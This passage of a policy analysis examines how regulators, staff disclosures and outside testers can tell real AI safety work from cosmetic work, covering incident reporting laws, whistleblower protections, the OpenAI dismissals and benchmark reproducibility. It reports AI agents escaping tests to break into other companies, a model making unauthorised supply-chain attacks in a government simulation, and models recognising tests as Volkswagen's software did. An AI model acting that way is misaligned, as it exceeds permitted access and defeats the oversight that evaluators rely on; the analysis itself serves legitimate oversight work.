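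A fine for hiding known incidents would also not punish the careless company's main fault, which is failing to notice incidents. California's reporting deadline runs from discovery. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The careless company never noticed 36 of its 40 incidents, so it missed no deadline for them.

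A better trigger would be an incident that someone else finds before the company does. Suppose outsiders eventually find a quarter of the incidents that each company missed. On average, they would find 9 from the careless company and 0.5 from the careful one, which missed only two. If each finding costs the company $20 million and incidents it reports promptly itself cost nothing, real work earns $170 million and cosmetic work earns $100 million. Real work is now $70 million ahead, after being $180 million behind with the same incidents and detection rates.

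### Reports from victims and outsiders

This rule works only if outsiders can report what they find. The state laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but do not require officials to review those reports. California's emergency office "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review the public's, and the New York and Illinois laws use the same words.

The reporting forms also suit developers better than victims. Each state asks why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved the internal use of a frontier model (one of the most powerful models). A hacked company would rarely know the answers. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed its breach before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. A more useful system would let victims report an unexplained intrusion and require developers to search their logs for a match.

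The EU's Code comes closer to this. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must check media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of incidents, and give users and third parties clear ways to report them. In the wiki case, though, the reports that mattered came from researchers who went looking on their own.

Outside reports can also show how much a company misses. Suppose that over several years outsiders find ten incidents at each company without knowing what the company has already reported. If the careful company had reported eight of its ten and the careless one only one, a regulator could estimate their detection rates at 80% and 10%. If the careful company files eight reports a year and the careless one four, dividing by these rates gives estimates of 10 and 40 incidents a year. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly. The method will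 overstate detection if the incidents that outsiders notice are also the easiest for the company to notice. It is also little help with misbehaviour that never leaves the company's own computers.

### Minimum standards for monitoring

A regulator could set a minimum standard for monitoring internal incidents. If the careless company had to detect at least half of its incidents, it would file 20 reports. At $20 million per report, cosmetic work would lose $120 million, while real work would still earn $20 million. The public could then learn something from the counts, although companies that did only the minimum monitoring would still look safer than they were.

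None of the four sets of rules specifies what share of incidents a developer must detect. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents and to follow their own description, so a developer can set itself an easy standard. New York and Illinois have the same requirement.

Planted incidents would make a stricter standard enforceable. Suppose an inspector hides 20 simulated incidents in a company's logs and requires the company to find at least ten. A company that detects 80% of incidents would fail less than one time in a thousand, and one that detects 10% would almost never pass. Few other checks of AI safety could distinguish careful companies from careless ones so reliably. But the planted incidents would have to resemble real ones and include kinds the company doesn't expect. Otherwise, the company could build a monitor that catches only the inspector's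 examples.

A cheaper first step is to require companies to keep good records. According to act legal, the Commission's guidance warns that evidence of the events leading up to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider learns of the incident. In July, Anthropic could find breaches from April because it still had the records.

### Near misses in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

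The crash helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report near misses and other hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes the names from the reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

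NASA warns against using the number of reports to measure how often a problem occurs, because the reports are voluntary. Investigators use the reports to find hazards, such as a confusing chart, and to warn everyone who might encounter them.

AI developers could use a similar system for events like those on the German wiki, which the state laws mostly leave out. Anonymity would be harder because so few companies build the most advanced models that a report's details might identify the company. The protection would also need limits like those in aviation, or a careless developer could claim immunity for every known weakness by reporting it.

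Protected reports would widen the payoff gap between real and cosmetic safety work indirectly, by warning other developers. A company would lose no credit for filing one, whether its own work was real or cosmetic. But a developer that had received a clear account of another company's failure could no longer claim that nobody had foreseen it. If the developer later had the same failure, an investigator could ask what it had done since the warning, and the lack of any recorded response would be strong evidence that its safety work was cosmetic.

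## What do protected disclosures by staff add?

Staff can tell an investigator things about a developer's response to a warning that its records omit, because companies write records selectively and sometimes after the event. The minutes of a meeting may show only that the company adopted a safety test, while an employee who attended may remember a manager rejecting a harder test because it would have delayed a release. Protected disclosure rules forbid retaliation, which makes it safer for that employee to speak.

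### What employees know

Whether safety work is cosmetic depends partly on why the company chose it. Two developers may publish identical test results even though one ran the tests its safety team asked for and the other rejected its team's request for stronger ones. Only people inside the second company know about the rejected request.

Employees also know what the company cut. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. This looked like an expensive commitment. In May 2024 Fortune reported a shortfall that no test of a model could have revealed. Citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, it said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team had never come close to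 receiving 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

Staff can help an honest company too. After a safeguard fails, they can explain which attacks the team considered and why it thought the safeguard would work, which helps an inquiry tell a sincere effort that failed from neglect. But most employees see only part of a company, so an engineer who knows that a manager cancelled one test may not know that another team ran a better one.

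### What the law protects

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, special rule | Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if lawful | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with authority over the risk |
| California, general rule | All employees in the state | Breaches of SB 53 or of other laws | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
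| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Workers, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the EU laws it covers, including the AI Act | Company channels and authorities; the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed US law) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses | Federal authorities, Congress, people inside the company |

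California's general rule requires only that employees have reasonable cause to believe what they report. METR notes that breaches of SB 53 could include misleading statements about catastrophic risk and violations of a developer's published safety policy. The rule therefore protects an employee who reveals that a safety claim is false. It helps less when the claim is true but selective, or when the policy commits the company to so little that the company can hardly break it.

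SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee covered by the special rule shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar protections. The bill also amends the state's general whistleblower law without listing who may receive a report, so METR thinks it may protect disclosures to the press.

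The European directive covers breaches of law, and the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A worker who says that a developer ignored a serious risk may therefore be reporting a breach, even if no rule specifically forbids the developer's conduct. The directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, and the EU's AI Office accepts reports of them through an online tool.

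The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast route that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider that amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

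### Where protection runs out

Much of what worries AI safety staff is legal, and 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a June 2024 open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws therefore did not help them. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current American law would protect a hypothetical employee who warned the government beforehand that OpenAI's agents might escape a test and reach Hugging Face's systems. SB 53's special rule would apply only if the employee reasonably feared a catastrophe, which the law defines by the same high threshold it uses for incident reports. The proposed federal law would require a "substantial and specific" danger, a standard that has protected federal workers for decades without requiring them to predict a catastrophe.

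SB 53 also protects only employees, although developers hire contractors to attack models, label data and run tests. A contractor's mistake let Anthropic's models break into three companies, and the contractor's staff might be the first to notice such a mistake. The Legal 500 says that Grassley's bill covers independent contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to the defence amendment.

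Confidentiality agreements discourage former staff from speaking out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. California now forbids contracts that prevent protected disclosures, and Illinois will do so once SB 315 takes effect. However, an agreement may still bind someone whose concern falls outside the protected categories or who wants to tell a journalist.

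Unvested shares, which employees receive only if they stay, can deter them from reporting problems even when no agreement forbids it. Suppose a researcher would lose $4 million in shares if dismissed and sees a 25% chance of dismissal for reporting a problem. Her expected loss from reporting would be $1 million, plus lost salary. If the law let her recover the shares and she had a 60% chance of winning her case, the expected loss in shares would still be $400,000. A remedy limited to back pay might not restore the shares.

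### Company policies

Companies can promise more than the law requires. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored nine companies out of 10 on each of 29 features of a good whistleblowing policy, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table shows the four highest scorers' overall averages, with the features most relevant to exposing cosmetic safety work.

| Feature | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
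|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Confidentiality agreements cannot block safety reports | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Protects reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects reports that the company deceived evaluators, regulators or the public | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Anonymous two-way contact with investigators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for complaints about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
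| Watches for retaliation for a year after an investigation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

xAI averaged 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. A zero can mean that the institute found no information, and Google's full policy isn't public, so its scores depend heavily on what it told the institute. In Future of Life Institute's edition of July 2025, Anthropic averaged 2.4, Google 1.5 and OpenAI 3.6. Some of the rise may reflect better policies, and some may reflect fuller evidence.

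A whistleblowing policy can itself be cosmetic, because it takes little effort to write and outsiders can't easily judge how it works. Meta received full marks for protecting reports that it had deceived evaluators or the public. It also obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company or disparaging it, on penalty of $50,000 per breach. The best evidence on any policy would be what happened to the people who used it, but all nine companies scored zero for measuring results such as how many people suffered retaliation for reporting.

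### Evidence from corporate fraud

Nobody has measured how often AI workers expose cosmetic safety work, but economists have studied who exposes corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors revealed 10% of the cases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of financial markets, revealed 7%. Employees revealed 17%, as many as the other two combined, although they had no duty to look for fraud.

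In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that speaking up led to dismissal, resignation under pressure or a major change in duties. These are the employees' own claims, and those who suffered may be more likely to become known. Still, the figure would discourage employees deciding whether to speak up.

Money seems to affect whether employees report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole difference.

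Rewards might also attract weak accusations. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, compared False Claims Act lawsuits brought under stronger and weaker financial incentives. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations, and raised both the share of suits that the government joined and the share that settled. If the extra suits had been mostly baseless, those shares should have fallen. In the payoff model, this suggests that rewards raised the exposure probability, qC, by more than the false-alarm probability, qR, though Grassley's bill offers no reward.

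Whistleblowing also seems to change what companies do afterwards. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) used complaints to the US Labor Department from employees who said their companies had punished them for reporting wrongdoing. Compared with similar companies, those named in complaints became less likely to misreport their finances and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years. The comparison makes it less likely that these companies were caught at an unusually bad moment and would have improved anyway.

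These results probably overstate what disclosure could do for AI safety now. An accountant can compare a suspicious entry with an accounting rule, but an engineer who thinks a safety test was too easy often has no agreed standard to cite. A court can order a company to repay money after accounting fraud, but the government may have lost no money to an inadequate safety test. Disclosure will work best where staff can point to something definite, such as a promised test that nobody ran.

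### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI then began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

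The staff found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the app Signal, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. He denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's secrets outside the company.

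The researchers link the dismissals to their safety work. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry and had argued inside the company that METR needed more access. He says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but "talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni had campaigned for developers to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Wang says she was told she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

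OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. OpenAI has not published the alleged violations, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

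The public evidence cannot settle the dispute. The timing fits the researchers' account, but a developer can have a legitimate reason to dismiss an employee who has also criticised it. Balesni said part of him hopes it was "just a badly executed investigation" by exhausted people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

Even if the researchers' account is accurate, SB 53 might not protect what they told METR, because its special rule doesn't list private evaluators as recipients of reports. Warnings to their own managers could qualify for protection if the researchers reasonably believed a catastrophic danger existed. OpenAI's policy had also scored zero for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies.

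### How staff guide auditors

An auditor with access to thousands of documents still has to choose which to read. Suppose a developer has 400 decision records, two of which show managers overruling a serious warning, and the auditor has time to read 20. A random sample has a 10% chance of including at least one of the two. If an employee can point to a group of 40 records that contains both, and the auditor samples 20 from that group, the chance rises to 76%.

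Suppose that an auditor exposes cosmetic work whenever she finds one of those records, and that staff give such a tip half the time. The exposure probability, qC, is then 0.43. With a false-alarm probability of 0.1 and an exposure loss, L, of $1 billion, real safety work earns $227 million more than cosmetic work. If fear reduces the chance of a tip to one in ten, while the auditor's skill and access to documents stay the same, qC falls to 0.16 and cosmetic work earns $37 million more than real safety work.

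The dismissals can frighten other staff whichever account of them is right. If OpenAI punished contact with evaluators, its staff have good reason to avoid them. If the three dismissed employees broke serious rules, their colleagues still can't tell which conduct led to the dismissals, because OpenAI hasn't said. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is one side's account, and no survey has tested it. Any such fear matters more because OpenAI's November agreements already limit which employees some assessors can speak to.

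Clear rules would reduce the uncertainty. In their letter to OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, the three researchers asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Anthropic partly did this that autumn in an agreement with METR. It told staff that they should share information with METR, except in categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. The same exception at OpenAI would have covered the three researchers' main concern, which was new architectures that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Developers have good reason to guard their architectures, so a better rule might let staff describe how a design affects safety without revealing how it works, or name a few evaluators who could hear the details in a secure room.

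Auditors can also protect their sources by talking to many people, so that managers can't tell who pointed the auditors to a record. This works poorly in a small team, where only two or three people may know about a decision.

### False and partial accusations

Employees can be wrong, and some have grudges. Suppose employees make serious accusations at 40% of companies that do cosmetic safety work and 25% of those that do real work. If every accusation goes straight to the press and people believe it, cosmetic work loses $120 million in the running example and real work loses $70 million. A developer that makes no safety claims loses nothing, so a careful developer would stop making them.

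Now suppose accusations go first to a confidential investigator, who confirms 80% of those against cosmetic work and 10% of those against real work. This makes the probability of exposure 0.32 and the probability of a false alarm 0.025. Real work then earns $155 million, while cosmetic work loses $40 million. Confidentiality protects the accused company as well as the person who reports, because the investigator can ask whether another team ran the cancelled test and the company can answer before anything becomes public.

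The result depends on who controls the investigation. If the company controlled it, and only one confirmed accusation in ten became public, cosmetic work would again be more profitable, by about $70 million. SB 53 requires large developers to give risk staff an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on the investigation. The channel can get a problem fixed without the public ever hearing about it. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google scored 8 for having an impartial person or department receive reports, Anthropic 5, and OpenAI and Meta 3. Only Google received any credit for letting people who file reports appeal, scoring 5.

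Penalties for false reports should apply only to people who knowingly make them. The European directive follows this rule, and five of the nine companies received full marks for protecting staff who make honest mistakes. A harsher rule would deter an employee who has seen one worrying document and cannot check the rest, even though an investigator could.

The investigator also has to answer promptly, or employees may go to a journalist instead. The EU directive requires acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. OpenAI received full marks for meeting both deadlines, while Anthropic scored zero on each. Three months is long if the concern is about a model due for release next week, so urgent reports need a faster route to someone who can delay the release.

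## Can outside teams repeat a company's safety tests and get the same answer?

A company can dismiss an employee or decline an auditor's request, but it has less control over people who test its public products. Another team can repeat a fully described safety test on the public model without internal documents or an insider's help. That makes repeatable external evaluation one of the cheaper forms of verification. However, a company can publish a reproducible result that has little to do with the danger from its models.

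### What a repeatable test has to specify

An outside team that wants to repeat a test needs to know:

- which version of the model the company tested, and with which safeguards, because a company can change a model without changing its name;
- the settings, such as how much the model may reason before it answers;
- the exact wording and format of the prompts;
- the surrounding software, or harness, which passes tasks to the model and controls what it can remember and which tools it can use;
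- how many times the company ran each task, and whether it reported every run;
- the scoring rule, including who or what judged the answers.

The harness alone can change a score substantially. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that tests capability, not safety. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, published on the same day in September 2026. The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations.

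The two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, but that explains little of the difference in their scores. At the highest effort, the scores were 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. At low effort, they were 17.5% and 98.0%, so an outside team that matched the effort but not the harness could miss the published figure by 80 percentage points.

Both harnesses have a purpose. ARC Prize wants to compare all developers under the same conditions, while OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), recommends testing its models with the settings it uses in its products. Two of those settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Readers misinterpret scores that are reported without their test conditions. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets,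 including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The same mistake could mislead people about safety, because a harness that made a model forget its plans would make it look less able to carry out a cyberattack, and therefore safer.

Prompts and scoring matter too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares some of its results with those of HELM, an older testing project. On ten tests, the two sets of model rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, the average correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the paper's did not. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both sets.

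An outside team could reproduce a safety score perfectly even if a bad scoring rule let a model earn it without making any judgment. In the R-Judge test, models label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising safe behaviour. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated that a model answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

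The model version is the hardest part of a test to keep the same, because most leading models run on their developers' own servers. Wang, Han and colleagues released their logs so that others can repeat their calculations, but they warn that nobody can fully ensure a new run uses the same versions of company-hosted models. A developer could solve much of this problem by keeping dated versions available to testers after it stops selling them.

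Official standards for reproducible AI tests are still new. Early in 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments from the US standards institute NIST, described consistent practices for such tests as "only beginning to emerge". In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published advice for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), on behalf of its ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The network advises them to record every change they make to a test, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. But the advice doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, most tests of AI agents, or tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and developers rely on those tests for many of their safety claims. The EU's Code of Practice does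 require its signatories to show that their model evaluations are reproducible.

### How many runs are enough?

A model's answers to the same prompt vary from run to run, so two honest teams will rarely get identical figures. They need enough runs to tell a real difference from chance.

Suppose two versions of a model fail a safety test at rates p1 and p2. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of runs they need for each version is then about

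n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Outside teams need about 765 runs of each version to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% rate. With 100 runs of each, the safer version would fail at least as often as the other in about 22% of comparisons. Rarer failures require far more runs, with about 7,800 of each version needed to distinguish 0.1% from 0.3%.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same prompt are correlated. If a team ran 10 prompts 77 times each, and results on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, its 770 runs would contain about as much information as 90 independent ones. NIST has since published a statistical method for measuring this uncertainty more precisely, which it demonstrated on 22 models. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, offers a free tool that keeps running a test only where the results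 are still too uncertain.

Checking a single published claim takes fewer runs, because the team can start from the company's figure. Suppose a company doing cosmetic safety work claims a failure rate of 1% when the true rate is 3%, while a company doing real work truthfully claims 1%. An outside team runs the test 100 times on each model and announces a problem if it sees four or more failures. The team would expose the false claim 35% of the time and wrongly accuse the honest company 2% of the time. In the running example, if exposure would cost a company $1 billion, it would earn about $234 million more from real work than from cosmetic work.

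A sincere company could still get into trouble by publishing a lucky result. A model with a true failure rate of 3% has a 5% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure. If the company advertised a rate of zero, an outside team that repeated the test and found failures would make it look dishonest. The company can easily protect itself by publishing the number of runs and the margin of error.

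### Repeatable tests of the wrong thing

A safety test may not measure safety even if every outside team confirms the company's figure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, measure anything beyond a model's general ability.

The researchers first gave 26 chat models a capability score, using 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the weighted combination of results that captured the most variation between models, about 71%. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking, where 100% means identical rankings and −100% means reversed ones.

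About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The capability tests' average correlation with one another was lower, at 67.5%. On other safety benchmarks, more capable models were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, with correlations between −28% and −43%, and much more inclined to agree with whatever the user believed.

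A developer that trains a larger model for commercial reasons will therefore tend to score higher on TruthfulQA without doing any safety work, and can present the improvement as progress on safety. Truthful answers are still valuable, but a score that rises with general capability is weak evidence of safety effort, so by Holmström's rule it should earn a company little extra credit.

Those models are now old, but later research has found related problems. Desai and colleagues analysed 48 benchmarks and 53 models, and found that benchmarks said to measure the same safety property often ranked models quite differently. Scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to scores on capability tests than to scores on other benchmarks in the same category. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models did worse. The results were similar for models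 released before and after October 2024.

Desai and colleagues give the bias benchmark BBQ as one example. A question might describe a man and a woman who go to the gym together and ask which one is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and the accuracy score can't separate the two. Desai and colleagues found that this score correlated more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. It is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

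A total score can also hide a serious weakness. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, studied HELM Safety, which combines several benchmarks into one number. Four of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of these, average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, too high to distinguish most models. The average on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%, but a single tendency to refuse could not explain which models passed which questions. Of the 398 HarmBench questions they used, only 56 concern chemical or biological harm, compared with 100 on copyright. A model that failed all 56 and passed everything else would score 86%, well above the 67% average.

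A company can also choose whichever benchmark makes its model look safest. Wang, Han and colleagues ran three benchmarks of agent safety on the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and last at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge. Its AgentHarm result may not reflect caution, since a model that tries to do harm and fails scores the same as one that refuses. The study was exploratory and tested each model only once per benchmark, but differences this large are hard to attribute to chance.

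*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks with the help of 29 experts and found recurring flaws in what the benchmarks measured, the tasks they used and how they scored answers.

Pairing tests can make some of these tricks harder. Models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on answering harmless ones, so a developer that had to publish both scores could not look safe simply by making its model refuse more.

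### Open tests and secret tests

Outsiders can check a published test for mistakes and run it themselves, but the company can train its model on the questions or close copies of them. A secret test is harder to train for, but nobody outside the testing organisation can tell whether the questions are sensible or the marking is fair.

As a compromise, a testing organisation can publish half of the questions, keep an equally difficult half private, and compare a model's results on the two. If the model fails 1% of the published questions and 6% of the private ones, the company has probably trained it on the published half, perhaps by accident. By the formula above, about 210 questions in each half would usually be enough to detect a difference that large.

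When a model runs on the company's servers, the company can see every question a tester sends, so private test questions do not stay private for long. If an organisation has 2,000 questions and draws 500 at random for each test, the company can't predict the next draw, but after five tests it will have seen about 76% of the questions. The organisation therefore has to keep writing new ones. It can publish the old questions as it retires them, so outsiders can at least check afterwards whether past tests were fair.

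A trusted public body could run secret tests on every developer's models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that uses questions the models have not seen. Its first tests will cover models that interpret images as well as text, so they won't settle disputes about agents that escape their controls. A single public body could also make the same mistake about every developer, and a second body with its own questions would reveal some of those mistakes.

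A company's own test results are harder for outsiders to judge when they don't know how the test relates to the model's training. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised it to explain which tests it had built after training, and how its honeypot test related to the training and to the Hugging Face attack. Readers of the first version had less information for judging Astra's perfect honeypot score.

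### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a test that was public, precise and easy to repeat. American regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory while the car ran on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds.

In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had met the limit when tested on rollers in a California regulator's laboratory.

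For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models, it admitted that software in the cars recognised the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test.

Other laboratories could have repeated the official test many times and got the same wrong answer. The road tests were less repeatable because hills and traffic affect emissions. But these factors could not explain such a large excess, and the BMW, also a diesel, emitted much less on similar roads.

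AI models can recognise tests even though nobody programmed them to. An outside team should therefore repeat the company's test exactly, then vary the wording, harness and setting. If the result holds only in the original version, the company's claim is much weaker than it looked. Examining a random sample of real use would come closest to testing the model under ordinary conditions, but only the company has those records, so the outside team would need inside access.

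### Testing by rivals and governments

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran in-house safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes tests for behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation and helping people misuse the models, with some outside safeguards switched off. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as Anthropic's models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse.

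A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, but it may go easy on a competitor that is testing its models at the same time. In this exercise, each company ran its own tests on the other's models instead of trying to reproduce the other's published results. The models tested were already on the market, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared in August (OpenAI, 2025).

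Government testers have since provided a stronger check. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, citing a test in which Astra never went beyond its permitted target. The test was inspired by the Hugging Face attack. But on September 28 AISI reported that in its own simulation, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a target by tampering with software the target relies on.

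AISI's test was different from OpenAI's, so it doesn't prove OpenAI's figure of zero wrong. But repeating OpenAI's test exactly would probably have given the same result, and AISI exposed the weakness by testing a new situation.

AISI has also had problems with its own testing. In August it disclosed unauthorised behaviour by AI agents during a comparison of two simulated computer networks. The comparison covered seven models in 122 runs, or about nine runs for each model on each network if AISI divided them evenly. That many runs can reveal an unexpected behaviour, but it is far too few to estimate how often a rare one occurs.

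### Legal protection for independent testers

Most independent researchers have no agreement with the company whose systems they test. To find out whether a safeguard works, they may have to break it, which a company's terms of use often forbid. The company could close their accounts, and some researchers fear lawsuits under computer-crime laws. A legal "safe harbour" would protect people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as not harming users and reporting dangerous flaws privately before making them public.

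Speakers at a workshop in October 2024 broadly agreed that outside testers needed this protection, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton University blog. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, contrasted AI with conventional software security, where testers have established rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when. With an AI model, it may be unclear whom to tell, since a flaw in one developer's model can affect every company that builds on it.

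Testers' fear of losing their accounts can greatly reduce the chance that cosmetic work is exposed. Suppose 20 independent teams each had a 2% chance of exposing a company's cosmetic work in a given year. The chance that at least one would expose it is 33%. If that fear deterred all but five teams, the chance would fall below 10%. Cosmetic work would then be more profitable in the running example, even if the testers never made a false accusation.

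A safe harbour has to cover critics as well as researchers the company likes, or the company can use it to choose its own auditors. Offering one also shouldn't count as evidence that a model is safe. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI safety testing, recommends judging a developer's openness to testing separately from its models' behaviour.

### Which claims can outsiders disprove?

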